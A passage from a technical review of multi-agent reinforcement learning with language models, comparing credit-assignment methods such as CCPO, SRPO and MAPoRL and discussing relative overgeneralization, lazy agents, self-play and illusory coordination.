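The division seems to matter. Restoring it to the new method lowered the 7B pair's score on OlympiadBench, a set of difficult problems, from 52.3 to 47.9. Removing the reward for influential turns lowered it further, to 45.3, so correcting the division alone wasn't enough. ReMA's training was also unstable, and its reward fell to zero after about 150 steps.

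The study's result resembles relative overgeneralization but has a different main explanation. Researchers could test for the averaging effect by training the reasoning agent with a fixed, competent planner and checking whether it still went quiet.

### Credit for what a helper adds

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*. In their set-up, a Thinker writes some reasoning and a Solver reads it and answers. With a shared reward, the Thinker gets full credit for a right answer even if the Solver would have found it alone.

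The CCPO method also has the Solver answer alone, and credits the Thinker with the joint answer's score minus the solo answer's. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the Thinker gets 1 when only the joint answer is right, 0 when both are right, and −1 when only the solo answer is right.

With GRPO, CCPO scored 1.0 to 2.2 points higher than shared-reward training on MATH500 for all four models. Other results were less consistent. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 57.5 to 45.0 on AMC23, a small set of competition problems. With a different optimizer, Olmo 3 scored higher on MATH500 with a shared reward (87.0) than with CCPO (84.4). Each figure comes from a single run, and CCPO used extra computation.

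To test whether the Solvers used the Thinkers' messages, Li and colleagues removed the Thinker at test time. MATH500 accuracy fell by 4.6 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 1.4 for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.6 for Qwen2.5-7B, so the messages helped somewhat. The scores with both agents match those of the CCPO-trained pairs, so the test appears to have used those pairs. This leaves open whether Solvers trained on a shared reward ignore their partners.

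CCPO's gains fit weak credit assignment better and are probably not evidence of relative overgeneralization. Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the solo result doesn't change the Thinker's expected update, provided the solo result doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote. The subtraction can only make the update less noisy. Relative overgeneralization comes from the expected update, so subtracting the solo result can't remove it. The full method also rescales the credit and gives the Solver a mix of team and solo rewards, which could have other effects.

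*COSAC* (2026) also provides evidence about credit assignment. It found that separate credit helped most when agents had to agree. Four Qwen3-0.6B models answered ten science questions in turn, each reading the earlier answers. When the models were rewarded for reaching the correct consensus, separate credit led to a final reward of 0.910, compared with 0.838 for multi-agent GRPO, although the error ranges just overlap. When the reward depended on individual correctness, multi-agent GRPO had the higher average.

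*SRPO* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives one shared advantage to all the outputs that feed into the same team decision. With Qwen3-4B, it averaged 61.3 on six maths tests, against 61.1 for Dr. MAS, a difference well within the margin of error. The comparison is more informative about lazy agents, because even plain multi-agent GRPO scored higher than a single agent, with 56.8 when the agents shared weights and 57.5 when they didn't, against 55.9. Some of the baseline figures come from earlier publications, so small gaps mean little, but the results suggest that not all teams lose to a single agent as ReMA did.

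### Training that improved collaboration

Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL*, make the averaging argument explicitly. In their simplified game, an agent earns $R_{\text{ind}}$ by working alone or a smaller $R_{\text{col}}$ by contributing a partial idea. Enough collaboration brings a higher reward, $R_{\text{syn}}$, later on. If the partner collaborates with probability $\pi$, the agent should collaborate only when

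$$(R_{\text{syn}} - R_{\text{ind}})\,\pi \ge R_{\text{ind}} - R_{\text{col}}.$$

With rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0.4, for example, the partner has to collaborate at least half the time.

They then calculated what happens over 10 and 20 turns. An agent that optimized its response to a fixed partner tended to avoid collaborating, even when the partner collaborated 50 to 70 per cent of the time. Two agents that optimized jointly collaborated far more. But Park and colleagues computed this joint outcome directly as an equilibrium, so the result doesn't show that learning agents would reach it. Avoiding a partner that will never adapt may also be the right choice. The game illustrates the averaging mechanism, but it involves no language models.

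Their experiments with language models were more encouraging. They trained pairs of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft language model, to answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own over three turns. A separate model scored the answers, and each agent's reward combined the score of its own answer with the scores of everyone's later answers. The researchers then tested teams of three on school maths problems (GSM8K) and on judging whether one statement follows from another (ANLI), scoring each team by its majority answer.

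| Training and test | First turn | Second turn | Third turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, tested on GSM8K | 67.7% | 68.8% | 64.0% |
| Trained on ANLI, tested on GSM8K | 67.7% | 71.2% | 72.0% |
| Untrained, tested on ANLI | 48.2% | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Trained on GSM8K, tested on ANLI | 48.2% | 49.9% | 50.7% |

The trained models did no better than untrained ones when they were given only the question, so the improvement came from using each other's answers. This is evidence against a general tendency for co-trained models to ignore their partners. Pretraining may be part of the reason these models used their partners' answers, since a model that can already solve about 61 per cent of the school maths problems alone gives its partner useful information.

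Copying successful teams worked less well here. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the best tenth of 12,800 debates between untrained models, and accuracy fell by about 11 points in both the second and third turns.

### One model in several roles

ReMA is a form of self-play because the planner and the reasoner share all their weights. An update that improves one role can also improve or damage the other, unlike an update to one of two separate robots. Two copies of a model also have the same knowledge, so the planner's output may add little that the reasoner couldn't produce alone. Letting one agent do nearly everything may then be close to the best joint policy. ReMA's pairs probably had more to gain from cooperating, since the new method did much better with the same models.

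*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) trains one model as both a Challenger that writes prompts and a Solver that answers them. The algorithm adds the two roles' losses together before updating the shared weights. *SPELL* (2025) describes several other systems in which one model sets tasks and then solves them. In all these systems, the roles have separate objectives, so no single team reward defines a best joint policy.

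Separate rewards can also cause poor outcomes. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning tends to lead language models to poor equilibria in social dilemmas. The cause is a conflict of interest, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, rather than relative overgeneralization.

### Looking for a known optimum

No one knows the best joint policy for two language models solving maths problems, so none of the maths and reasoning studies above can compare a trained team with it. A perfect score is an upper limit on how well that policy could do, but the models may be unable to reach it. Researchers can only set a lower limit, by training the same models another way and getting a better score.

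High accuracy doesn't prove that agents are cooperating, either. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (So, Jang and Kim, 2026) studied systems that optimize the agents' roles and connections without changing the model's weights. A system optimized for legal questions scored 41.8 per cent on a science test, slightly more than the 38.9 per cent of one optimized for science. But a measure of how well its agents' outputs matched their assigned roles fell to 22 per cent of its value on legal questions. The paper calls such cases illusory coordination. They resemble lazy agents, but because the model wasn't trained, they can't show what reinforcement learning would do.

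Small games with known payoffs would allow a direct test. *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025) fine-tuned language models on classic matrix games and also paired players from separate training runs, which can reveal private conventions. When a game had several equilibria that required coordination, the fine-tuned models tended to settle consistently on one. To detect relative overgeneralization, researchers would also need to check whether that equilibrium was the best one, since a pair that always played the suboptimal (b, b) in the climbing game would also be consistent.
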